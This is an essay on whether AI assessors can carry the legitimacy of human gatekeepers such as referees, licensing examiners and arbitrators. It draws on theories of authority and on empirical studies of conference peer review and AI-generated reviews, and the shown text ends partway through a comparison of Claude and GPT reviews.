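# Whether AI judgments can carry the legitimacy of accountable expert gatekeeping

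## What gatekeepers do and what makes a judgment legitimate

Gatekeeping means deciding, on behalf of an institution, whether to let a work, a person or a claim through. Journal editors and referees judge manuscripts, licensing boards judge would-be doctors and lawyers, and arbitrators and judges rule on legal claims. The people who lose often think the decision was wrong, but the institution still expects them to abide by it. Philosophy and law have long asked what justifies that expectation. The question has become practical again because institutions have begun to use AI assessors, which are AI systems whose output is used to judge a paper, a candidate or a dispute. A more accurate machine ought to have more authority than a referee if the referee's authority comes only from usually being right, but the extra accuracy may not help much if that authority comes from something else.

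### Three gates

In the mid-1950s Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson found that patients who took insulin developed antibodies that bound it. Immunologists would not accept this. *Science* rejected the paper, and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* at first did too. Yalow (1977) recalled in her *Nobel Lecture* that the second journal accepted it only after she and Berson compromised by removing "insulin antibody" from the title. The editors made these decisions for their journals and, less directly, for their readers. They decided where the finding would appear and under what name, but not whether insulin antibodies exist, and *Science* could not stop Yalow and Berson from submitting the paper elsewhere.

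A licensing examination can keep even an experienced lawyer from practising in a state. Kathleen Sullivan, a former dean of Stanford Law School who had argued cases before the US Supreme Court, failed the California bar examination in July 2005. She already held licences in New York and Massachusetts, but neither these nor her experience exempted her from having to pass. California's examiners act for the state's highest court, which controls admission to the profession there, so she could not practise as a California lawyer until she passed at the next sitting.

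The third gate is arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute hand it to a private decision-maker. John Sutter, a New Jersey paediatrician, accused the insurer Oxford Health Plans of underpaying him and other doctors. His contract required disputes to go to arbitration, and both sides agreed that the arbitrator should decide whether it also let Sutter bring the claim on the other doctors' behalf. The arbitrator decided that it did. Oxford asked the federal courts to overturn that decision, and in *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013) the Supreme Court unanimously refused. The justices held, without endorsing the arbitrator's reading of the contract, that the parties had bargained for it and that even a grave error of interpretation was no ground for setting it aside.

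Gatekeepers have more to justify when the people they turn away have fewer options. A rejected author can go to another journal, a candidate who fails an exam can retake it but can't go to another examiner in the same state, and a party that loses an arbitration has little recourse.

Unlike most arbitral awards, a credential is also a promise to third parties. Patients choosing a surgeon and hospitals hiring one rely on the licence because they have no good way to test the surgeon themselves, and they bear the harm if the board was careless. A licensing board therefore has to answer both to candidates and to the people who rely on its licences, and their interests can conflict. A candidate wants a fair hearing and a chance to object, while a patient may care about little except whether the surgeon can operate. Readers of a published paper are in a somewhat similar position to patients, since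 most cannot repeat the experiment.

### Advice, gates and two kinds of authority

A referee's report is advice as long as the editor is free to ignore it. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, quotes the editors of *The Lancet* assuring readers in 1989 that "reviewers are advisers not decision makers" at their journal. But if an editor follows the referees every time, the referees are deciding, whatever their job titles. A better check is how often the office-holder prevails when the two disagree. The same check applies to an AI assessor that supplies "only a recommendation".

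People also tend to confuse two kinds of authority when they talk about experts. Someone has epistemic authority when their say-so gives others good reason to believe something, and practical authority when their decision gives others a reason to comply even if they disagree with it. The Sutter award shows the difference, because it gave Oxford a reason to go through with the wider proceedings but gave its lawyers very little reason to change their minds about what the contract meant. A retired surgeon watching a trainee operate is in the opposite position. Her opinion may be the best available evidence of the trainee's ability, but she can't issue a licence. An examination result usually carries both kinds of authority, as evidence for employers and as a ruling for the candidate, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse.

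*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) illustrates the same gap between competence and entitlement. Suppose you have an excellent investment record and care about your friend, who spends on impulse and likes risky bets. You would manage your friend's finances better than your friend does, but you are still not entitled to manage them. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, would not treat this example as settling the general case, because they tie the right to direct people much more closely to how well those people do by following the directions.

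### Being entitled and being believed

Legitimacy, in the sense that matters for gatekeepers, means that the decision-maker is entitled to make the decision, whether or not people believe it. Stone and Mittelstadt call this normative legitimacy. They distinguish it from descriptive legitimacy, or acceptance, which is people's belief that the decision-maker is entitled. They trace the descriptive idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief that lends prestige to those who exercise it. Social scientists mostly work with the descriptive notion because they can measure it with a survey, but it is a mistake to treat the survey result as settling whether the decision-maker is entitled. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate could be right even if everyone else disagreed.

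The public can trust an institution that does not deserve it, and that trust does not make the institution's conduct any better. Volkswagen is one of Stone and Mittelstadt's examples. The public regarded the company as an upstanding corporate citizen until 2015, when it emerged that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted.

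Stone and Mittelstadt think this kind of gap is especially likely with automated decision systems because people stop re-examining an institution once it is part of daily life, computation gives an impression of objectivity, and many systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them. These reasons justify suspicion but do not establish that any given system lacks legitimacy. They do make public comfort with an AI assessor weak evidence that it deserves its role. Acceptance is still worth studying (experimenters have done a good deal of this), partly because gatekeeping does not work for long if everyone bypasses it, and partly because the threat of losing public support can make an institution behave better.

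The same paper borrows the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds a power, how they exercise it, and what they use it for. "Why is it Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, who sets my bail?" is a who-question. Whether Smith is consistent, gives notice and allows challenges are how-questions. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that only answers to who-questions can make power legitimate, and they treat accuracy, fairness and efficiency as how-questions. On their view, people could still object to a perfectly accurate and fair system if whoever controlled it had no right to decide. They may be right, but making this view part of the definition of legitimacy would rule out most of the candidates before anyone had examined them, so it is better treated as a position to test.

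### How refereeing became a gate

Journal refereeing is a good case for studying where a gatekeeper's authority comes from, because historians can trace how people built that authority, much of it recently.

For decades the standard account was that of the sociologists Zuckerman and Merton, whose 1971 paper *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* traced the referee to the Royal Society of London in 1665. In March of that year the Society's council ordered that Henry Oldenburg's new *Philosophical Transactions* be printed under its licence, "being first reviewed by some of the members". Zuckerman and Merton saw in this the faint beginnings of a system in which an authoritative body turned the mere printing of scientific work into its publication. They classed referees, along with teachers, critics and coaches, as "status-judges", people whom an institution charges with evaluating how well others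 perform their roles.

Baldwin calls the popular version of this story mostly a myth. Historians who went back to Oldenburg's correspondence found that Zuckerman and Merton had misunderstood or misdated some of it. Oldenburg controlled the journal so tightly that people sometimes called him its author. Learned societies did vet what went out under their names, but to protect their reputations and keep out sedition and heresy, and a member of sufficient standing could expect his colleagues to approve his work with little scrutiny. Baldwin has since written a book on the subject, and Retraction Watch's *The surprising (and brief) history of peer review as we know it* (2026) opens with the same dispute over 1665.

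Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science, disputes this correction in *Peer review as conflict* (2017). He cites the wording of the 1665 order and the example of the Paris Academy of Sciences, whose publication committee was reviewing papers in the 1760s and sometimes told authors to add citations. He is right that the idea of review is clearly older than the nineteenth century. But he also grants that the practice became very formal only in the middle of the twentieth, which is enough for the argument here.

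According to Baldwin's history, William Whewell proposed in 1831 that two Fellows of the Royal Society report on each paper submitted to the *Transactions*, and that the Society publish their signed report. He and the mathematician John Lubbock reviewed the first paper, but disagreed so strongly that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society continued to use written reports but made them confidential. At this stage, referees advised the editor on whether a paper might embarrass the journal, and did not necessarily judge whether its findings were true. Later in the century, as journals multiplied, scientists complained that too many bad papers were being published, and some began to see the referee as a guardian of the scientific literature as a whole.

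Many good journals did not use external referees. The French Academy's *Comptes rendus*, founded in 1835, went without them to publish faster, and commercial journals relied on their editors. When the editor of *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen to a referee in 1936, Einstein withdrew it, objecting that he "had not authorized you to show" it to specialists before printing. He was used to German journals, where the editor decided what to publish. *Nature* had no systematic external refereeing until 1973, as Baldwin explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018).

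This is consistent with a survey from the early 1960s, cited by Zuckerman and Merton, in which 71 per cent of 156 journals in 13 countries made some use of referees. American journals often sent out only the papers that looked doubtful, so a journal could count as using referees even if its editor accepted most papers alone.

Their own survey of 83 journals also shows that rejection rates depended heavily on the field. In 1967 history journals rejected 90 per cent of submissions on average and physics journals 24 per cent. The difference came partly from page space and partly from how far each field agreed on standards. Editors also seemed to differ in which mistakes they preferred to risk. High-rejection journals followed the rule "when in doubt, reject" and lost some good papers, while low-rejection journals followed "when in doubt, accept" and printed some weak ones. A gatekeeper's verdict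 therefore depends on which error they think is worse, as well as on their opinion of the paper.

On Baldwin's account, money turned refereeing from an option into a mark of credibility. US federal spending on research grew by a factor of 25 between 1948 and 1953, and legislators began to ask what they were paying for. In the 1970s three of them attacked grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) as frivolous. One, Congressman John Conlan, claimed that NSF staff ignored referees when it suited them, and demanded that the agency release the full reports with the referees' names. The NSF replied that referees would not be candid without confidentiality. At hearings in July 1975 many witnesses described review by colleagues as essential to science; one called it "an indispensable component" of how agencies allocate funds. The NSF agreed to give referees' opinions more weight and set up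 an office to audit their use, and the proposals for congressional oversight went away. The label "peer review", which spread in the same years, helped because it implied that only a scientist's expert peers could judge the work.

Foreign journals also adopted refereeing, partly for fear of losing American authors, and by the 1990s few holdouts remained. Yet in 2011 a British parliamentary report still found "little solid evidence on its efficacy". Refereeing, then, spread more because of a dispute over who should judge science than because anyone had measured how well referees judged it.

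This is mainly a history of acceptance, so it doesn't show that referees became entitled to their role in 1975 or that they weren't entitled to it before. But it does show that the present arrangement is newer than science itself, so it can't be treated as beyond revision on grounds of age. *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review* (2023), for example, makes the legitimacy of AI review depend on its fit with the scientific community's norms, which have changed a great deal within living memory.

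### Four candidate sources and a way to test them

Four things might give a gatekeeper's decision its authority.

Accuracy is how often an assessor's judgments match the truth, or the standard the institution exists to apply. Measuring it requires a ground truth, an independent standard for checking whether a judgment is right. One eventually became available in the insulin antibody case, but there may never have been one for Sutter's contract beyond the arbitrator's own reading.

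Accountability is having to explain a judgment to someone who can question it and impose consequences. It often comes with contestability, the judged party's ability to appeal a decision to someone who can change it. An examining board can have either without the other. For example, a court might discipline careless examiners but not grant any candidate a re-mark.

Someone has standing to make a decision if the parties or the institution appointed them, authorised them or agreed on them to make it. Sutter's arbitrator had standing because both sides had put the question to him, so an equally learned lawyer could not have decided it in his place.

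Reciprocity means that people who judge others are subject to the same kind of judgment themselves, or share the burdens of the practice with those they judge. Referees normally write papers that other people referee, and bar examiners who are lawyers once sat a bar examination.

Real gatekeepers tend to have some of each, which makes it hard to see which of the four makes their decisions binding. In the removal test, we start with a gate where all four are present, take one away while holding the other three fixed, and ask whether the decision still binds. A decision binds if the losing side has a reason to comply even while thinking it wrong, whether or not they will comply or can be made to.

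A stranger who sends both sides of a dispute an award that neither asked for lacks standing, even if he has read the file, reasons as well as the real arbitrator, would answer for his mistakes, and has been a party to arbitrations himself. An arbitrator whom both sides agreed on lacks accuracy if he is right no more often than a coin flip. Examiners lack accountability if they owe nobody an explanation and nobody can sanction them. A referee lacks reciprocity if he has never submitted a paper and never will. AI assessors make these cases less fanciful than they used to be, because an institution can now acquire a judge that has some of these four properties and lacks others.

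The test has weaknesses. The sources can depend on each other. Examiners who never have to explain themselves may get careless, so removing accountability could also reduce accuracy, and the thought experiment has to stipulate that it doesn't. If two sources would each be enough alone, removing either one changes nothing, and one could wrongly conclude that neither matters, so it helps to also do the reverse test of keeping one source and removing the other three. The answer may also differ between kinds of gatekeeping, since a patient relying on a licence and an insurer bound by an award expect different things of the person who decided.

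## Whether being right is enough

The plainest argument for letting an AI assessor decide appeals to accuracy and nothing else.

1. A gate exists to track a standard, such as whether a paper is sound or a candidate competent.
2. People should defer to whoever tracks that standard best.
3. An AI assessor may track it best.
4. Where it does, people should defer to it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why a journal should keep a referee who makes more mistakes than an available machine. How often AI assessors are right is a separate question, so we can assume for now that some are more accurate than humans.

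### The service conception

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) contains the best-known defence of deferring to the better judge. Raz called his view the service conception because it holds that authorities earn their position by serving the people they direct. It consists of three theses.

Raz's normal justification thesis holds that one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) borrows Jeremy Waldron's example of a motorist who will drive more safely and efficiently by obeying New Jersey's speed limits than by working out the best speed for each stretch of road. Such a motorist has reason to treat the state as an authority on speed.

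The dependence thesis holds that authorities should base their decisions on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. In Raz's example, an arbitrator's decision should sum up the reasons that already bear on the dispute. The pre-emption thesis holds that the decision then replaces those reasons. A party who weighs them all again, counting the decision as one more reason, is treating the arbitrator as an adviser.

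Some arithmetic supports pre-emption, though it can sound servile. Suppose an editor judges 70 per cent of papers correctly and an AI assessor 90 per cent, each answers yes or no, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 per cent of papers, and the assessor will be right about roughly four-fifths of those. An editor who always defers is right 90 per cent of the time. If she overrules the assessor in a random half of the disagreements, she is right only 80 per cent of the time.

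The conclusion changes if she can tell when the assessor is likely to be wrong. She may know that it misreads a certain kind of experiment, and she may be right in most of their disagreements about those papers. She should then overrule it on those papers and defer to it on the rest, even if it is the better judge on average.

Raz tied authority to the reasons of the person subject to it. The people who turned away the insulin antibody paper presumably knew less about insulin antibodies than Yalow did, so she would not have formed truer beliefs by deferring to them. If the rejection bound her at all, it was because she had some other reason that the editors were better placed to serve, perhaps a reason to let journals ration their pages by a common procedure. Similarly, a candidate who fails the bar examination has a reason not to harm clients, and the examiners may judge that risk better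 than she can. Most gatekeeping mainly serves readers, clients and patients, and the person who has to comply may get little from it. Raz's account allows for this, since duties to others are among a person's reasons. But the case for deference then depends on what the judged person owes to others, which an accuracy score cannot establish.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out further conditions that Raz attached. Under the independence condition, conforming to the relevant reasons has to matter more than deciding for oneself. This protects the friend who spends on impulse from others' authority, because running your own finances has some value even if you do it badly. It protects fewer people from gatekeepers, since hardly anyone thinks surgeons should license themselves.

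In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr argues that for certain decisions, being right matters less than being collectively our own or being made by a responsible moral agent. He adds that no decision belongs to this class by nature, but only because people put it there. Deciding which problems a field should care about seems a better candidate than spotting a sign error in an equation.

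Raz also wrote in 2006 that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise, and thinks Raz has to choose between the two views. On the stricter reading, even an extremely accurate assessor has no authority over people who cannot find out that it is accurate, so a vendor's unpublished test results would not be enough, however good they were.

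### Deferring in belief

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account of authority from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, you should treat someone's belief as authoritative if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Their belief then replaces your own reasons on the question. For example, a patient who has read three web pages about a rash and then sees a dermatologist should accept the dermatologist's diagnosis rather than average it with what they read.

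Jennifer Lackey has objected that someone who sets all her own reasons aside has no way to notice when an expert has gone badly wrong. She thinks people should instead treat experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence. This seems right, and it probably matters more with AI assessors, which can miss things that a human novice would catch. An editor can defer on almost every paper and still keep enough of her own judgment to recognise nonsense.

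Zagzebski wrote about deferring to people, but a good track record could also justify deferring to a machine. An accurate AI assessor can therefore have epistemic authority over an editor, and over an author if she knows the record and has no special evidence of her own. But authors often have special evidence, or think they do, and a gatekeeper's decision has to bind them anyway.

### Knowing best and being in charge

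In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that political decisions can be better or worse, and that some people know more about which are better. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. According to Rondel, Estlund's reason is that coercive power needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Reasonable people disagree about the right outcomes, and therefore about who the experts are, so an appeal to correctness can't give them a shared justification.

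Suppose two camps of psychologists disagree about whether small, inventive experiments deserve publication. They will probably also disagree about which AI assessor is most accurate, because each camp scores the assessors by its own standard. Telling the losing camp that the chosen assessor scored 95 per cent does not settle the dispute, because that score is based on the standard they reject.

Estlund had states in mind, and his objection fits journals less well because they cannot coerce anyone. It fits bar examiners better, since practising law without a licence is generally an offence.

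Instrumentalists, who think power should go to whoever would use it with the best results, have a good reply. Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to power over others, so any claim to such power has to rest on results. Someone must decide who becomes a surgeon, and keeping a less accurate board also harms people. If the board misjudges 5 per cent of 10,000 candidates and a machine would misjudge 3 per cent, keeping the board means 200 more misjudged candidates. Those candidates and their future patients could reasonably object.

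Critics also object that Estlund's requirement seems to fail its own test, because some apparently reasonable people reject the idea that power needs a universally acceptable justification. Estlund avoids the contradiction by counting people as qualified only if they accept the requirement, which will look like stipulation to everyone he excludes.

Arneson's reply gives an institution a strong reason to appoint the more accurate assessor, but it gives much less support to the claim that people must defer to the most accurate assessor before anyone has appointed it. An instrumentalist has to worry about what happens if everyone who believes himself the best judge starts issuing rulings. The obvious remedy is to require people to follow the appointed judge even when a better one is available. An instrumentalist who adopts that rule has given up the premise that people should defer to whoever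 judges most accurately.

In some disputes, accuracy may not be necessary. Two neighbours who agree to toss a coin for a strip of land have reason to abide by the result, though neither thinks the coin shows who owns the land. If they had instead hired an arbitrator to weigh their arguments and he was right no more often than the coin, their complaint would be that he had not done what they asked. But a medical licence awarded by coin toss would be worthless to patients.

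### The gatecrasher

Accuracy can fail to justify a verdict even when everyone agrees on the standard and the odds. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the classic example in 1977, though the numbers here are more extreme than his. A stadium holds 1,000 spectators. Ten bought tickets and the other 990 climbed the fence, but nobody recorded who paid. The organisers pick one spectator, John, at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. In an ordinary civil case they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that John did not pay is 99 per cent.

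Many people, including lawyers, still refuse to hold John liable. The psychologist Gary Wells found a similar reluctance in experiments about a bus accident, published in 1992. Participants put the chance that a company's bus was involved at about 80 per cent whether the evidence was traffic statistics or a fallible witness, but they were much more willing to hold the company liable when the evidence was the witness.

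The refusal causes more errors than it prevents. If the organisers sue all 1,000 spectators, the court will make 10 mistakes if they win every time and 990 if they lose every time. The refusal also cannot be explained by saying that 99 per cent is too low. Suppose that half the crowd paid at a second stadium, and that a witness who is right nine times in ten about who paid and who climbed testifies that John climbed. The chance that he did is 90 per cent, and few people would object to a finding against him, although the risk of a mistake is ten times as high as in the first stadium.

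David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call a finding sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had the facts been different. If John had bought a ticket, the witness would probably not have said that he climbed, but the attendance figures would have been practically the same.

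They then ask why a court should care, since they doubt that the law should accept more errors for the sake of verdicts that amount to knowledge. Their answer concerns incentives. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and a liable spectator pays $50. If the court relies on the attendance figures and the organisers sue everyone, John owes $50 either way, so buying a ticket only adds $20 to his costs. If the court relies on the witness, buying a ticket costs him $25 on average (the price plus a one-in-ten chance of wrongly paying $50) and climbing costs him $45, so he has a reason to buy one.

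Philosophers still dispute the diagnosis. Judith Jarvis Thomson had earlier required evidence to have a suitable causal link to what the defendant did, and some people would find John liable. Sensitivity still seems the most useful of these ideas for gatekeeping because one can test for it.

An AI assessor is well calibrated if, for example, about 99 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 99 per cent turn out as predicted. The figure for the stadium is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone can't answer John's complaint. Consider two assessors that screen papers for fabricated data. One flags a paper because the same image appears, rotated, in two figures. The other flags a paper because 99 per cent of past submissions from the same address contained fabricated data. Both might be 99 per cent confident and right equally often. But an honest author at the suspect address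 can object that nothing she did in the laboratory could have changed the second assessor's verdict, and she has less reason to stay honest if journals use it.

This objection applies to human referees as well as machines, since referees also take account of addresses. But developers can test a machine assessor by giving it the same paper with the fault repaired to see whether the verdict changes, then altering only the address to see whether the verdict stays the same. An editor can't erase a referee's memory and have him review the paper again. A headline accuracy figure doesn't show how an assessor would do on these tests. Besides being accurate, the assessor has to respond to the facts of the particular case, which is close to what Raz asked for in his dependence thesis and to Cyr's warning about spurious correlations.

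How much this matters depends on how the verdict affects people. Blood services turn away donors who have recently visited malarial regions, even though nearly all of them are healthy. Few donors feel wronged, presumably because being turned away does them little harm and doesn't imply that they did anything wrong. A finding of fraud or incompetence needs better grounds because it is an accusation and can do more harm.

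### Where there is nothing to check against

In the stadium example, there is a fact about whether John paid. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that referees often have no such fact to judge against. The paper takes ten major criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines, mostly for computer science conferences, and sorts them by whether reliable ground truth exists at the time of the decision.

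| Ground truth at decision time | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Relatively reliable | Completeness of reporting |
| Limited | Technical correctness, adequacy of methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility, ethics |
| Unavailable | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity |

A referee can see from the manuscript whether the authors left out something they should have reported. Correctness is harder to judge, because everyone can miss a deep error until later. Judgments of novelty depend on which literature the referee knows and on what counts as a non-trivial advance. Nobody can establish a paper's future importance when reviewing it.

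Wang and colleagues based this classification on earlier research and their own reading of it, so it is more an argument than a measurement. It puts quite different problems in the same row. A paper's significance often becomes clear, but too late to help the editor, as happened with insulin antibodies. Whether a paper fits a journal may never have a definite answer, because fit is roughly a matter of whether the journal's editors and readers think the paper belongs there. Novelty is partly a matter of fact. An AI assessor that can search the whole literature might settle better than any referee whether anyone has published a result before, but that would still leave open whether the advance is large enough to count.

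The gap affects both how developers build AI assessors and how anyone checks them. As Wang and colleagues point out, AI reviewers learn from past reviews, and developers tune and validate them against human judgments that came from the same inconsistent process. Wang and colleagues grant that a single model may apply one standard more evenly than a crowd of referees. But its judgments could be consistent and still be systematically wrong.

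It is hard to say what "more accurate than human reviewers" would mean if agreement with human reviewers is the only available score. An AI assessor might predict a panel's majority better than any one member could, but it could never show that it was right and the majority wrong, because the scoring would count every such case as an error. Developers could instead score it on how well it predicts later citations, but many editors would deny that their journal exists to publish whatever people will cite.

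Correct judgments on every criterion would still not settle whether to publish a paper. Wang and colleagues note that no explicit rule determines how a referee turns the criteria into a recommendation, or how an editor turns the recommendations into a decision. An editor choosing between a correct but dull paper and a brilliant but doubtful one is therefore partly setting the journal's standard, so the premise that gatekeeping exists to apply an existing standard is only half true of journals. Someone has to be entitled to set the standard, and skill at applying one does little to qualify them for that. Wang and colleagues respond by limiting the influence of any judgment that has not survived independent scrutiny.

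### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is the opposite case. A mathematician, or now an AI system, can write a proof in a language called Lean, in steps small enough for a computer to check mechanically. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, such formal proofs aim to eliminate the role of expertise and persuasion.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in all dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case the year before. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version a day later, and released both on 26 October with an announcement titled *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

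Once Lean has accepted a proof, a referee has nothing to add about whether the steps are valid. A referee who doubts the result can run the check again, and his seniority won't affect the outcome. Refereeing is less reliable for this purpose. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, though Quanta Magazine describes them as minor and correctable. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture in 2013. After he repaired some problems, it ran to more than 500 pages, which few people could hope to check. A formal verification settled the matter in November 2026.

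The proof assistant Lean is a good test of whether accuracy alone is enough. Nobody appointed it to judge theorems, it cannot be held accountable for mistakes, and it has no peer-reviewed publications, yet mathematicians have excellent reason to believe what it verifies. Accuracy therefore does seem to be enough for belief, at least when anyone can confirm the accuracy for themselves, as Raz's stricter condition would require.

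Someone still has to read what the computer has proved. Lean verifies the statement as someone coded it, and if the code misrepresents the original conjecture, the result is what noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls "a theorem that is true and off target". This was a concern with an earlier OpenAI release, on 6 October, which covered 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing statements takes far less work than checking proofs, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

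A referee can also insist on a clear explanation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher who read another of OpenAI's proofs complains that the write-up dwells on routine preliminaries and introduces its key idea deep in the fourth section, without drawing attention to it. He adds that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. OpenAI seems to accept the general point, since it called its manuscripts of 26 October "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to help organise the work of understanding them.

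Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard that same month. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the field stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly where AI tools can produce the argument with little work, and give more credit for exposition and new questions. They also hold that authors remain responsible for a paper's claims even after a formal check.

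If journals follow this advice, referees will spend less time on correctness, which a computer can increasingly settle, and more on whether a paper is clear and whether it matters. Clarity and importance are among the criteria for which Wang and colleagues found no ground truth. The release of 6 October alone contained roughly 150 results with Lean certificates. Each certificate is a reason to believe a theorem, but an editor with room for ten papers would still have to choose which results to publish.

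## How accurately human and AI assessors judge

An AI assessor may not have to be very accurate to match human referees, because referees often disagree with each other. The best measurements of this disagreement come from machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the organisers have experimented with their own review procedures.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0 per cent, according to *Has the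 Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

The 2021 committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average. If each had chosen papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Their actual disagreement was about a third lower. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 25.9 per cent of papers, against 37.5 per cent for random selection at that year's acceptance rate.

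In 2021 the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, but would have accepted only 15 per cent of those the first rejected. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, the members called the paper borderline, with no real dispute about it, in 48 per cent of their responses. But the two committees also reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously, on 24 papers, and in some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

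None of this measures accuracy directly. If every paper has a right answer, each of the 203 disputed papers was misjudged by one committee or the other, so their average error rate was at least 11.5 per cent. It could have been much higher, because the experiment can't detect mistakes that both committees made. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate this with two imaginary committees that would agree perfectly because both pick papers by the length of their reference lists.

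Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of each 2014 score was shared by all the paper's reviewers, how much reflected the reviewer's general harshness, and how much was peculiar to that reviewer and that paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared and peculiar parts were about equal. They call the shared part objective, but that seems too favorable a term, since the shared part would also include any prejudice that every reviewer holds.

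Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Accepted papers span a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see, and citations are a crude measure of merit. Still, the standard these reviewers set for an AI assessor to beat is not high.

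### Which review do people prefer?

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major artificial intelligence conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, using tools to run code and search the web, and then checked its draft for unsupported claims. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

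Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses, about a third of them on AI reviews. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. On the other three criteria, respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors of their own and offer unhelpful suggestions. The same reviews could both catch more errors and make more, since a review that raises more points has more chances to do both.

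Forty-seven per cent of committee members agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had trouble catching, and 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was weak judgment of novelty, significance and impact, criteria for which human referees mostly have no ground truth either.

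The respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score could not get their paper rejected.

Another part of the study came closer to measuring accuracy. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of published papers, one at a time, and checked how many the AI reviews caught. The full system caught 64 per cent, ranging from 45 per cent of errors about significance to 76 per cent of errors of correctness. A single prompt to the underlying model caught 43 per cent. But no human referee took this test, and false alarms did not count against a reviewer's score, so one who objected to nearly everything would have done very well.

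### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to answer the objection that the human reviewers in such comparisons may be tired volunteers. They used 124 drafts that university faculty had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to write long, constructive reviews before an author approaches a journal. The drafts had received 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent had rated their review as high or very high quality.

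Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then judged each pair of reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs, and that its choice in the other two depended on which review came first. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each without knowing who or what had written the reviews, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

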